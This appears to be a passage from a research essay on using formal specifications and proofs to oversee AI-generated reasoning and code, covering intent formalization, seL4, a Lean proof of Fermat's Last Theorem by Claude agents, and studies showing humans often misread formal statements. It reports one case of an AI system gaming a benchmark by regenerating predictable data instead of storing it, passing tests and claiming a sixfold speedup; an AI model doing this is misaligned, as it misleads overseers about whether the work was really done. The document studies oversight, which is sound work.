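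Even with a perfect model of the world, the formal statements might not express what somebody wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this the central problem for the reliability of AI-written code. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A formal specification settles which one the program must do, but somebody has to know which one the user meant. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

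Experts can also misjudge a specification, as another of Lahiri's examples shows. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both requirements, because an empty list has no elements to violate them. The specification needed a two-way arrow ("if and only if") instead of a one-way arrow ("implies"), to require every shared element to appear in the result as well.

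An automated test found the mistake. It takes an input with a known correct output, alters the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, but the faulty specification would also accept 2 alone. The same evaluation turned up three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones. But the method depends on good examples of correct output, which have to come from someone who knows what the user wants.

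*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar failure in security software that AI agents wrote and a prover checked. One routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes, packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof obligation passed. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the fault. The tests were a weaker check than the proof, but they came from an independent source.

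Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, bring the two objections together by distinguishing three gaps.

| Gap | What may fail to match | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | The program and its stated requirements, within the model | Yes, if the proof system is sound |
| Requirement gap | The stated requirements and what people want | No |
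| Model gap | The model and the real world | No |

Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an AI system that had to speed up a program for storing data. The system regenerated the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, which let it pass every correctness test and report about six times the original speed. The requirements did not include the obvious rule that the program must keep whatever its users put in it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to write it down. They argue that people can often judge a particular behavior more easily than they can state the rule behind it, and that people discover some of what they want only when they see a result they dislike.

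Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding detail to the model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to ask whether the larger model is faithful. Extra AI reviewers don't help much either if they work from the same incomplete requirements.

Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between intent and specification, and that an explicit specification at least lets many people inspect it and object. By contrast, when a method such as Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, it isn't entirely clear how those principles translate into behavior. Ammann's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the gap as a special weakness of formal methods, but it doesn't settle how wide the gap is.

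Ammann also opposes leaving the modelling entirely to AI, since that would let in the AI's mistakes and any hidden aims it had, and proposes that narrow AI systems assist human experts instead. Many translate-then-execute systems lack this safeguard because the model writes the formal statements on its own. The 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI acknowledges that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and in that plan Ammann lists Lahiri's article as further reading. Supporters and critics largely agree about where the remaining difficulty lies but disagree about how bad it is.

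### Does all of the uncertainty remain?

People who say the problem has only moved may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that the same uncertainty remains in full, that it remains in a form fewer people can judge, or that the result is worse than before because a certificate encourages people to trust it.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, so it removes some of the uncertainty. One commenter under Ammann's post argued that, given the guarantees, any error must lie in how well the model or the specification matches the world. In the lab example, that leaves only a few places to look, which is useful even if the number of errors stays the same. An error in a page of prose reasoning could be in any sentence.

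A more defensible version of the claim is that an executor removes only errors of inference, which may be a minority. If two of every ten wrong answers come from bad inference and eight from misreading the question, perfect execution removes at most a fifth of the errors. As models get better at inference, that share may shrink further, and so may the benefit of an executor, at least on short problems.

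### Can fewer people judge what remains?

The people who know the lab best may not be able to read the formula, and Lahiri's list example suggests that even specialists miss things. This objection is strong if the choice is between prose and raw formulas.

However, a system can ask people about examples instead of showing them formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user what the output should be. For the shared-elements task, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has ruled out repeated elements without reading any logic. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly evaluated AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool.

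The same method could work for the lab rule. A system could ask a security guard whether an escorted contractor might be in the canteen, and the answer would reveal that the formula is reversed. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and each answer checks only one case, so a mistake that none of the questions covers will remain. Still, the number of people who can judge a formal statement depends partly on how the system presents it, which designers can change.

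### Can a certificate make matters worse?

The most serious charge is that a checked answer can do more harm than an unchecked one. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, argues that an undetected translation error leads the system to issue a "confidently wrong certificate", which is worse than none "because it survives scrutiny a bare prediction would not".

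Translators have many chances to make such mistakes in fact-checking. To check the claim that unemployment is falling, a system has to choose a period and a revision of the official figures. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted formal method for fixing the time span of a claim like this, so a derivation could be flawless for a period the speaker never meant. They also relay the objection that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. No improvement in translation would fully answer that objection.

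Whether certificates make matters worse overall depends on how people respond to them. Suppose an ordinary system is wrong 10% of the time, and wary users catch 70% of its errors. Then 3% of its answers are errors that get through. A certified system might be wrong only 4% of the time, but if its users relax and catch only 10% of the errors, 3.6% get through. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that users catch, the certificate does net harm when

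*e*(certified) × (1 − *c*(certified)) > *e*(ordinary) × (1 − *c*(ordinary))

These numbers are invented. Kekatos and colleagues cite research that measures mistranslation in legal reasoning, but they found no equivalent for fact-checking, and they don't measure how much certificates make readers less careful. Their claim that a wrong certificate is worse than none is plausible for an individual case, but it doesn't imply that a system with certificates is worse on average. In one case they report, a system called VeriFin translated financial claims for a solver and accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

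The executor can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that a solver's wrong answer can become a spurious proof, which gives false assurance "exactly where assurance matters". The paper proposes accepting an answer only when a separate, verified checker approves a certificate for it. This works because the problem and the answer are both formal. Such a checker can't confirm that a formula matches the English sentence it was translated from, because the English isn't exact enough to compare with the formula.

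A wrongly encoded condition is probably more dangerous when certificates pass between organizations. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching certificates, where feasible, to consequential actions by AI agents. Such a certificate proves only that the action satisfies the encoded condition, and the paper leaves the rest to governance and risk management. A person who receives one from another organization may never have seen the original request, and so may be unable to tell that the condition is wrong.

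Kekatos and colleagues want each verdict to come with a separate statement of what the formal method guaranteed and on what grounds, but they do not conclude that fact-checkers should avoid such methods. In Dana's case, the report would say "Dana was in the lab, if every escorted contractor is in the lab" instead of just "yes". A reader who saw the condition would be much more likely to reject it.

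### When moving a difficulty is progress

Much of the critics' argument depends on the word "only". Moving a difficulty is progress if people can deal with it more easily there, and sometimes they clearly can. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*. This requirement captures everything wanted of the circuit's arithmetic, and a model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both of the outer gaps close, but only for this property. Timing, power use and behavior at high temperatures would each need their own requirements and models.

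A specification that forbids an AI system to cause harm is at the other extreme. Writing it formally requires deciding what harm is, which was already the hard part. Most uses fall between the two extremes. Even for the short lab rule, someone had to judge whether people follow it.

Hatfield-Dodds prefers threat modelling, which raises the question of whether people would find more problems by putting their effort into something other than formal statements. With a formal model, a machine can work out every consequence of the listed assumptions, including combinations that nobody thought to consider. Direct threat modelling leaves more time to ask what is missing from the list. Krentsel and colleagues note that formalization can itself expose hidden assumptions, so the two activities overlap. Neither is likely to be better for every kind of system.

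The dispute therefore comes down to several factual questions:

- How long are the formal statements, including the definitions and background facts they rely on, compared with the reasoning or code that people would otherwise have to review?
- How often do people who read those statements notice that one is wrong, and does it help more to know logic or to know the subject?
- Can machines detect mistranslations that people miss, without relying on the same misunderstanding that caused them?
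- Does a successful check cover the reasoning that led to an answer, or only the answer itself?
- Do favorable answers to these questions still hold when the translator has something to gain from a wrong translation and can choose where to put the error?

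## How long the formal statements are

How much reading a translate-then-execute design saves depends heavily on the task. In mathematics, a reader can check a one-line statement instead of a proof that fills books, but in an everyday logic puzzle the formal premises may be longer than the original text. It is easy to overstate the savings by leaving out the definitions a statement relies on, or by counting every line of a machine-written proof as reading avoided.

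### A one-line theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the most favourable case so far. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. One way to write it in Lean is:

`theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean during the run, the statement of the goal. The agents produced the rest, adapting 106 files from earlier projects. The proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic puts it at over five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics, on which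 the proof builds.

The agents' platform had checked each proof separately, assuming that the theorems used in the proof were true. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and built them as a single Lean project. That build would have failed if the final theorem relied on `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the whole proof. The build also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from Anthropic's.

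Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a more modern proof, compiled the code and ran comparator himself. "It checks out," he wrote in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right, so he thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work. For him the news was how much AI can now formalize.

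A reader who wants only the final theorem can ignore almost everything the agents did. They built formal versions of advanced objects such as modular curves, and they sometimes wrote false statements. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma before another found a counterexample. Even an undetected mistake like this could not have changed the meaning of the final statement, which uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and order. The reader also doesn't need to know that, as Buzzard points out, the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formalization covers the smaller ones, and the kernel would have rejected the proof if they had not been covered.

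A ratio of 13 million lines to one greatly exaggerates the saving. About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of those in the proof files are copied from elsewhere in the project. The realistic alternative was to read Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, which is 129 pages long and relies on a large technical literature. In 1993, two months into an intensive review of an earlier version, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that Wiles needed about a year to repair. Reading one line instead of doing that kind of work is still an enormous saving.

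### Length hidden in definitions

The line is short partly because it uses terms already defined in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users, Ericson's *Will FLT be formalized soon?* (2023), Jireh Loreaux showed how much those definitions matter by posting a trivial "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The file looked normal except for a few lines near the top, which redefined powers so that *xⁿ* always equals 1. The theorem then meant only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Kyle Miller went further, with a file that made Lean silently replace the theorem with the statement "True". Lean's command for listing axioms showed nothing suspicious.

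Comparator would catch both tricks if a trusted person had written the statement separately. It would not help with another example from the same discussion, in which Oliver Nash had Lean confirm that 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0. The real answer is −1, since 12³ is 1,728 and the other two cubes add up to 1,729, but Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at 0. The line would mislead most readers without any tampering, because they would assume ordinary subtraction and nothing in the line shows that Lean's definition is different.

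Fermat's theorem can be stated with a few familiar definitions. Statements in modern research mathematics are seldom this simple, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment shows. In 2019 Peter Scholze worked out a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was right. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts that he asked Lean users to check it, and that one of them, Johan Commelin, began by entering the statement the group would eventually have to prove.

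By May 2021, after six months, about a dozen people had formalized the part that worried Scholze most. Getting from there to the full theorem took fewer than ten lines on paper but more than a year in Lean, which lacked definitions for some of the objects involved when the project began.

The finished theorem takes about three lines. It states that certain Ext groups, which are algebraic objects that mathematicians compute from a pair of other objects, are all zero. If the team had accidentally defined every Ext group to be zero, the theorem would have been true, easy to prove and worthless. The team joked about this, then realized that outsiders would need some way to rule it out.

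They answered with a folder of examples, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains. Each example is a small theorem showing that a definition behaves as a mathematician would expect:

- For the real numbers, they proved that any number system with a few standard properties is a copy of Lean's real numbers. A reader who accepts those properties doesn't need to know how Lean constructs the numbers.
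- For one of the types of space in the theorem, they built a concrete example, so the theorem isn't about something that doesn't exist.
- For Ext, they solved a textbook exercise whose answer is a group with *n* elements. This could not happen if Ext were always zero.

The exercise rules out only some mistakes, since a wrong definition could still give the right answer in one case. The team also proved that their Ext has a "universal property", a description that only the correct construction satisfies. This is much stronger evidence, but it depends on another definition that Mathlib lacked at the time, so a careful reader has to check that one too.

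These examples let readers judge familiar facts about a definition instead of the definition itself, but there is still a lot to read. The community's explanation of a three-line statement runs to several thousand words and assumes a reader who knows the mathematics. That reader still saves work by skipping the proof, but the number of lines in the statement is a poor guide to how much.

### The specification of an operating-system kernel

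The specification of seL4, the operating-system core, is much longer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the core's C code follows an abstract specification, which describes what each operation does but not how. They can write their main theorem as "*M*C refines *M*A", meaning roughly that the C program never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Like the Liquid Tensor theorem, the statement is short only because its terms have long definitions. *M*A is defined by a 4,900-line specification written for the proof assistant Isabelle.

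| Text | Lines | Length relative to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 1 |
| C code | 8,700 | 1.8 |
| The same C code, translated into Isabelle | 15,000 | 3.1 |
| Proof | 200,000 | 41 |

The proof would fill about 3,500 pages, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, but it is fairer to compare the specification with the code, which is only two or three times as long. Klein and colleagues stress the comparison in a common notation, where the specification is a third of the size of the code. They concede that a cynic might complain that the proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as the specification, but reply that the specification uses simpler concepts and is faster to reason about.

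Some of the saving comes from what the specification leaves open. For example, the scheduler decides which task the processor works on next, and its abstract version takes five lines. They allow it to pick any task that is ready to run, or the idle task, which does nothing useful. The more detailed version adds priorities, queues and time limits. A kernel that always chose to idle would satisfy the five lines, so a user who needs urgent tasks to run first has to read the longer version or write an extra requirement.

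The specification also had mistakes at first. Proving that a detailed design matched it led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the design, and about half of these fixed bugs. So 4,900 lines were too many for experts to get right by careful writing alone, although attempting the proof helped them find mistakes by comparing two descriptions of the same system.

Readers also have to accept assumptions that the 4,900 lines don't include. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the proof leaves out the code that starts the system. The team also assumed that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and used ordinary testing for some instructions that manage the processor's caches. Klein and colleagues note that a more detailed model of the machine would give higher assurance. Readers could then assume less about the hardware, but they would have more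 formal text to check.

Line counts are only a rough guide to how much an overseer must check. In a 2009 mailing-list post, *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, a member of another verification project doubted that they measure trustworthiness well. That project had about 20,000 lines of formal text for its model of the hardware and the C++ language, but most of them proved useful facts about the model rather than describing it. An overseer could have skipped much of that text but might have needed an hour to check a single dense line of the model.

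### Logic puzzles

Translation saves the reader much less work on everyday logic puzzles, because it usually produces about one formula per sentence. In the example of Dana and the lab, three English sentences became four formal lines, and the reader also has to know what the three predicates mean.

The formal version may need to be longer still, because a solver lacks the background knowledge that readers supply without noticing. In the puzzle about Harry and *Walden*, adding the two unstated facts doubles the number of statements.

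In return, the overseer doesn't have to check the reasoning. In Dana's case that reasoning is a single step, so the overseer gains little. The overseer gains more when a puzzle has few clues and many possibilities. Five golfers can finish in 120 orders if there are no ties, and ten golfers in more than 3.6 million. A dozen formal clues might leave only one order, and the solver can eliminate the rest without anyone having to follow its steps. The clues are still about as long as the English text, but the overseer now reads them in place of a much longer argument.

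Some of the background can also be reused across stories. The system that worked out Vincent's relationship to Gabrielle used a fixed table of family rules, so a reviewer could check the table once and then check only the two facts from each new story.

### Settings that need a world model

Statements about physical or social settings are the hardest to keep short, because they need a world model as well as a requirement. The requirement "No contractor is in the lab without an escort" takes one line, but proving that a door controller ensures it also requires a description of the doors, the badges and what people do in the corridor.

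The length of such a model depends more on how many things need separate treatment than on how many it covers. A rule that begins "for every door" is equally long for two doors or two hundred, just as one line covers every equation in Fermat's theorem. The text grows when the doors differ, for example if one is a fire exit that unlocks during an alarm and another has a sensor that fails in cold weather. Interactions can add much more. If every pair of components needs its own description, ten components need 45 descriptions and a hundred need 4,950.

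Engineers can limit this growth by choosing a design that is easy to describe. The seL4 team kept almost all device drivers outside the kernel and let it respond to interrupts only at a few chosen points, partly to have fewer interactions to reason about. Nobody can redesign a laboratory's staff or an economy in this way.

A deliberately conservative model can be much shorter than an accurate one. Klein and colleagues often let their hardware model do almost anything, because the less behavior it prescribed, the less they had to assume about real machines. This worked because they could still prove what they needed. A model of a building in which people may do anything would also be short, but it would allow an employee to hold the door open, so nobody could prove that contractors always have escorts.

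Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write much of the world model, which would reduce the work of writing it. People would still have to audit just as much text, and perhaps more, because a model can generate thousands of lines so easily that there is little pressure to keep the text short.

### Libraries of reviewed definitions

If experts have already checked a definition, later readers can rely on it without reading it again. Mathematics has gone furthest in collecting such definitions. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reports that the library Mathlib held 41,257 definitions and 99,058 theorems in September 2022. Contributors test a proposed definition by using it to prove standard theorems, and discard those that turn out to be unwieldy. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, a survey of this process, therefore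 treats inclusion in such a library as a sign that a definition is good.

"Good" here includes being convenient to use, which is not quite what an auditor wants to know. Subtraction that stops at 0 saves Lean's users from handling negative numbers at every step, but it would mislead a newcomer. Definitions also change. Baanen (2025), in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, points out that mathematicians switch easily between several descriptions of the real numbers, but on a computer they have to pick one definition and keep to it. So a library greatly reduces the number of definitions each reader has to check, but the reader still needs to know its conventions.

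Even with Mathlib, some problems need new definitions. Problems on Lean's public leaderboard should be statable mostly in Mathlib's existing terms, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". One problem is to prove that the tricorn, a fractal, is not path-connected, meaning that some pairs of its points cannot be joined by a continuous path inside it. The statement fits on one line in Lean, but it depends on a definition of the tricorn written for that problem. A page of setup is quick to review by the standards of research mathematics, but it is many times longer than a one-line statement.

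Similar libraries could help elsewhere, since many projects could share a formal model of the C language or of a popular processor. They will probably help least with social concepts, because two contracts may use "contractor" or "escort" differently, and a precise shared definition would then be wrong for one of them.

### Which tasks save the most

The examples differ so much that an average would mean little.

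| Task | What a person has to read | What it replaces | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line in familiar terms | 129 pages of proof and the literature behind them | Enormous |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Three lines, and evidence that the definitions are right | A proof that its author did not fully trust | Large, for specialists |
| seL4 | 4,900 lines, and assumptions about the compiler and hardware | 8,700 lines of C | Two or three times |
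| Short logic puzzle | About one formula per sentence, plus background facts | A few steps of reasoning | Little or none |
| Door controller in a real building | The requirement and a model of the building and its users | The controller's code | Possibly negative |

The saving is greatest when a few well-understood definitions have consequences that take a lot of work to establish. It shrinks when most of the difficulty lies in describing the situation, because an executor can't shorten the description. Many questions people ask chatbots are therefore poor candidates, since they contain a lot of specific detail and need only a few steps of reasoning.

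A theorem's statement stays the same length however long its proof becomes, but software gains requirements as it gains features, and its proofs can grow even faster. Adding one feature to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code but interfered with so many established properties that repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort. The project's proof files had reached about 500,000 lines by 2015. AI could now take over much of the proof work, which would greatly reduce the human effort formal verification requires but would not shorten the specifications.

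Using more of the Fermat project than its final theorem requires more reading. The project contains its own versions of several famous theorems, but they cover only the cases the argument needed, and its documentation warns against citing any of them as the general result. Anyone who wants to reuse one has to read its statement and the definitions it depends on. If we assume, for illustration, five minutes per statement, reading all 29,511 would take about 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. During the run, Claude agents usually reviewed a statement before others tried to prove it, but they mainly checked whether it was true as written, and a true statement can still differ from the textbook theorem it is named after.

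## How well people read formal statements

A short formal statement saves an overseer work only if the overseer can tell what it permits. Few experiments test this, and their results are mostly discouraging. People often fail to notice that a statement is wrong, and they tend to be about as confident in their wrong judgments as in their correct ones.

### A small formula in temporal logic

Most of the experiments use temporal logic, which engineers use to write rules about how a system behaves over time. One version, signal temporal logic, can also refer to measured quantities such as speed and distance. Suppose that a robot has to reach a flag within 20 steps without coming within one space of an opponent, and that someone writes this rule:

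F[0,20](AtFlag) ∧ G[0,10](Distance > 1)

F ("finally") means something is true at some moment in the time window in brackets, and G ("globally") means it is true at every moment in the window. The formula requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and to stay more than one space from the opponent for the first 10.

| Robot's route | Does the formula allow it? | Is it safe? |
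|---|---|---|
| Keeps clear of the opponent and reaches the flag at step 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Runs into the opponent at step 5 | No | No |
| Keeps clear until step 10, runs into the opponent at step 12, reaches the flag at step 15 | Yes | No |

Someone who imagines only the first two routes will think the formula is fine. To find the mistake, they have to search for a route like the third, which satisfies the formula but still ends badly.

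### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can read formal statements. They first reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors. They then recruited 62 adults, some through a pool of volunteers from the general public and others by writing to formal methods research groups. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods.

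The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by taking a flag back to its home region while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of rules for blue's plans, and participants decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a plan in which blue loses.

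Each person read instructions, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned extra money for correct answers. The rules appeared in one of three formats: a raw formula, English text with one condition per line, or a decision tree.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the cases were valid.

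Participants approved the rules more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. People who understood each condition still had to work out what the conditions allowed in combination. Rule length made no significant difference either, but all the rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

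Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate (the correlation was 0.28), but they were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts in general. Siu and colleagues also note that such experts often use specifications at a higher level, for example to learn a system's properties, and may not have practice checking them by hand.

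### Practice and feedback

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people explore what the rules allowed. The 55 participants judged rules for a single robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps while avoiding stationary opponents. Each person labeled ten sets of rules, longer than those in the first experiment, as "valid" or "invalid".

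A control group gave only its answers. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before calling the rules valid, or one losing route before calling them invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each route followed the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

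The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing between two answers would score 50% on average, so this result doesn't show that people had become better readers since the first experiment.

Even some correct answers came from misreadings. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. Among people shown invalid rules, those who correctly rejected them were *less* likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules than those who wrongly approved them. Some readers evidently rejected invalid rules because of a danger that the rules excluded.

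This time, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve rules did not reappear. Each group had fewer than 20 people. All the training took place in one session, but much of the evidence for this kind of teaching comes from courses that last a semester or longer, so a longer course might work better.

One participant described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught, a promising method because it directs attention to the worst behavior the rules allow, which an auditor needs to find.

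### Common misreadings

These two experiments measure how often people make mistakes but give little detail about which ones. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes in detail for linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of signal temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to the logic contained an error. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

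One survey covered students on an applied logic course over several years and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the students made mistakes in 23% to 24% of their answers and the researchers in 15%. When translating English into formulas, the students were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. This is mildly good news for translate-then-execute designs, in which a model writes the formulas and a person only has to read them. But reading errors were still common, even though the formulas were very short.

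One of the most common misreadings concerned the formula "Red U Green", where U stands for "until". In everyday English, "the red light stays on until the green light comes on" can be true even if green never comes on and red stays on forever. In linear temporal logic, the formula also requires green to come on eventually. About half of the 57 students in one round missed this requirement, as did most of the 11 students in another round and two of the researchers.

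In the lab with the escort rule, a world model might contain the assumption "Locked U GuardArrives". An auditor could reasonably take this to mean that the door stays locked as long as no guard has come. But the formula is true only if a guard eventually comes, so a prover could use it to show that nobody will ever be trapped inside. The auditor would have approved an assumption about the guards without noticing it.

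Readers also commonly misread a formula as stronger than it is by supplying a missing "always". In this logic, G means "always", and a formula without it applies only to the first moment. Four of the researchers made this mistake with one formula about a red light. Suppose the lab's rule were "if a contractor is inside, an escort is inside", with no G in front. Any day that began with an empty lab would satisfy it, whatever happened afterwards.

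### Easier notations

Some of these mistakes depend on the notation, which designers can change. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) compared three notations in two experiments with 216 participants in total. Fixed patterns such as "*a* precedes *b*" were the easiest to understand, followed by a query language for monitoring events and then linear temporal logic.

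In a related experiment, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019, *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*) tested 215 students on writing formal statements instead of reading them. The students formalized rules about loans, surgery and renovation work in buildings with lead paint. Three experts scored how much of each rule's meaning the formal version captured.

| Participants | Temporal logic | Event queries | Patterns |
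|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students with at least a year of work experience in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Students did much better with patterns than with temporal logic, but even with patterns they captured only about half of the meaning. Their scores don't apply directly to auditors, because auditors don't have to write anything.

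The article also shows how easily experts can make mistakes. It presents "¬activity2 U activity1", where ¬ means "not", as a correct formalization of the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". Under the article's own definition of U, the formula also requires activity 1 to happen eventually, but the English rule is also satisfied if neither activity happens. Greenman and colleagues documented this misreading of "until". A pattern such as "activity 1 precedes activity 2" would spare readers the problem, provided the pattern was defined correctly.

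### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

The best evidence on how well people read AI-written statements comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program, and raises an error if it isn't. The experiment used 26 short Python functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion about its output, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

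Eighty-six Python programmers each saw ten functions, with a description of what each function was meant to do, and judged whether an assertion written for it was correct. They could assume the functions themselves were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

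Kaufman and Murali illustrate the difficulty with a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A model's assertion requires that if the function returns "true", the list contains two *different* numbers closer than the threshold. This is wrong for the list 1, 1. The two entries are as close as possible, so "true" is the right answer, but the assertion rejects it. The assertion is also incomplete, because a function that always returned "false" would pass.

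In the experiment, an assertion was "incorrect" if it rejected at least one right answer. People may notice this kind of error without looking for it, because a correct program will fail the check. An incomplete assertion is more dangerous for oversight because it lets a faulty program pass. The programmers also rated how complete each assertion was, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect.

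Interviews with ten developers help explain the errors. The developers often compared each clause of an assertion with the matching phrase in the documentation. This can reveal a missing clause, but it works less well when a clause mentions all the right things and relates them wrongly, as the reversed rule about escorted contractors does.

### What an approval is worth

Lahiri argues that one well-chosen condition on a class of objects can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which makes review manageable. Having less to read helps, but the value of the review also depends on how often readers reject a bad statement.

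Suppose that a tenth of a system's formal statements are wrong and that auditors perform like the Python programmers. Out of 1,000 statements, they would approve 51 of the 100 bad ones and reject 234 of the 900 good ones. About 7% of the approved statements would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the audit. If two readers had to approve each statement and their mistakes were independent, that share would fall to about 5%. Real readers share misreadings, such as the one about "until", so a second reader would probably help less.

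Overall accuracy is a misleading way to measure such an audit. In this example the auditors would judge 71.5% of the statements correctly, while someone who approved everything would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. As models make fewer translation mistakes, approving everything will score even higher. A bias toward approval does little harm while the statements are right, so it could go unnoticed until one is wrong.

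It isn't certain how general the bias is. It appeared among the capture-the-flag players and the Python programmers, and Siu and colleagues saw signs of something similar when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data. It did not appear in the route-drawing experiment, but accuracy was low there too, so the bias is not the only reason to doubt human audits.

The experiments may also underestimate how well professional auditors would do. Most participants were new to the task and spent only a few minutes on each item. A team that spends a week on one specification, with tools and a good knowledge of the subject, should do better. In other ways the experiments were easier than real audits, because the statements were short and the participants knew exactly what the system was supposed to do.

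Much of this evidence also comes from one family of notations, temporal logic, which is notoriously tricky. A mathematician reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has a much easier task than someone working out what a robot might do under several nested time limits.

### High ratings for generated specifications

One recent result seems more encouraging. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. The researchers asked 17 master's and PhD students, all trained in the specification language, to rate specifications from five sources, including a set written by people, without knowing which was which.

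The students rated how well the specifications captured what a program was meant to do. SpecSyn's specifications averaged 4.07 out of 5, the human-written ones 3.95, and those from an older system, SpecGen, 3.92. These differences were not significant. The other two systems scored much lower, at 2.93 and 1.62, so the students did distinguish the weakest specifications from the rest.

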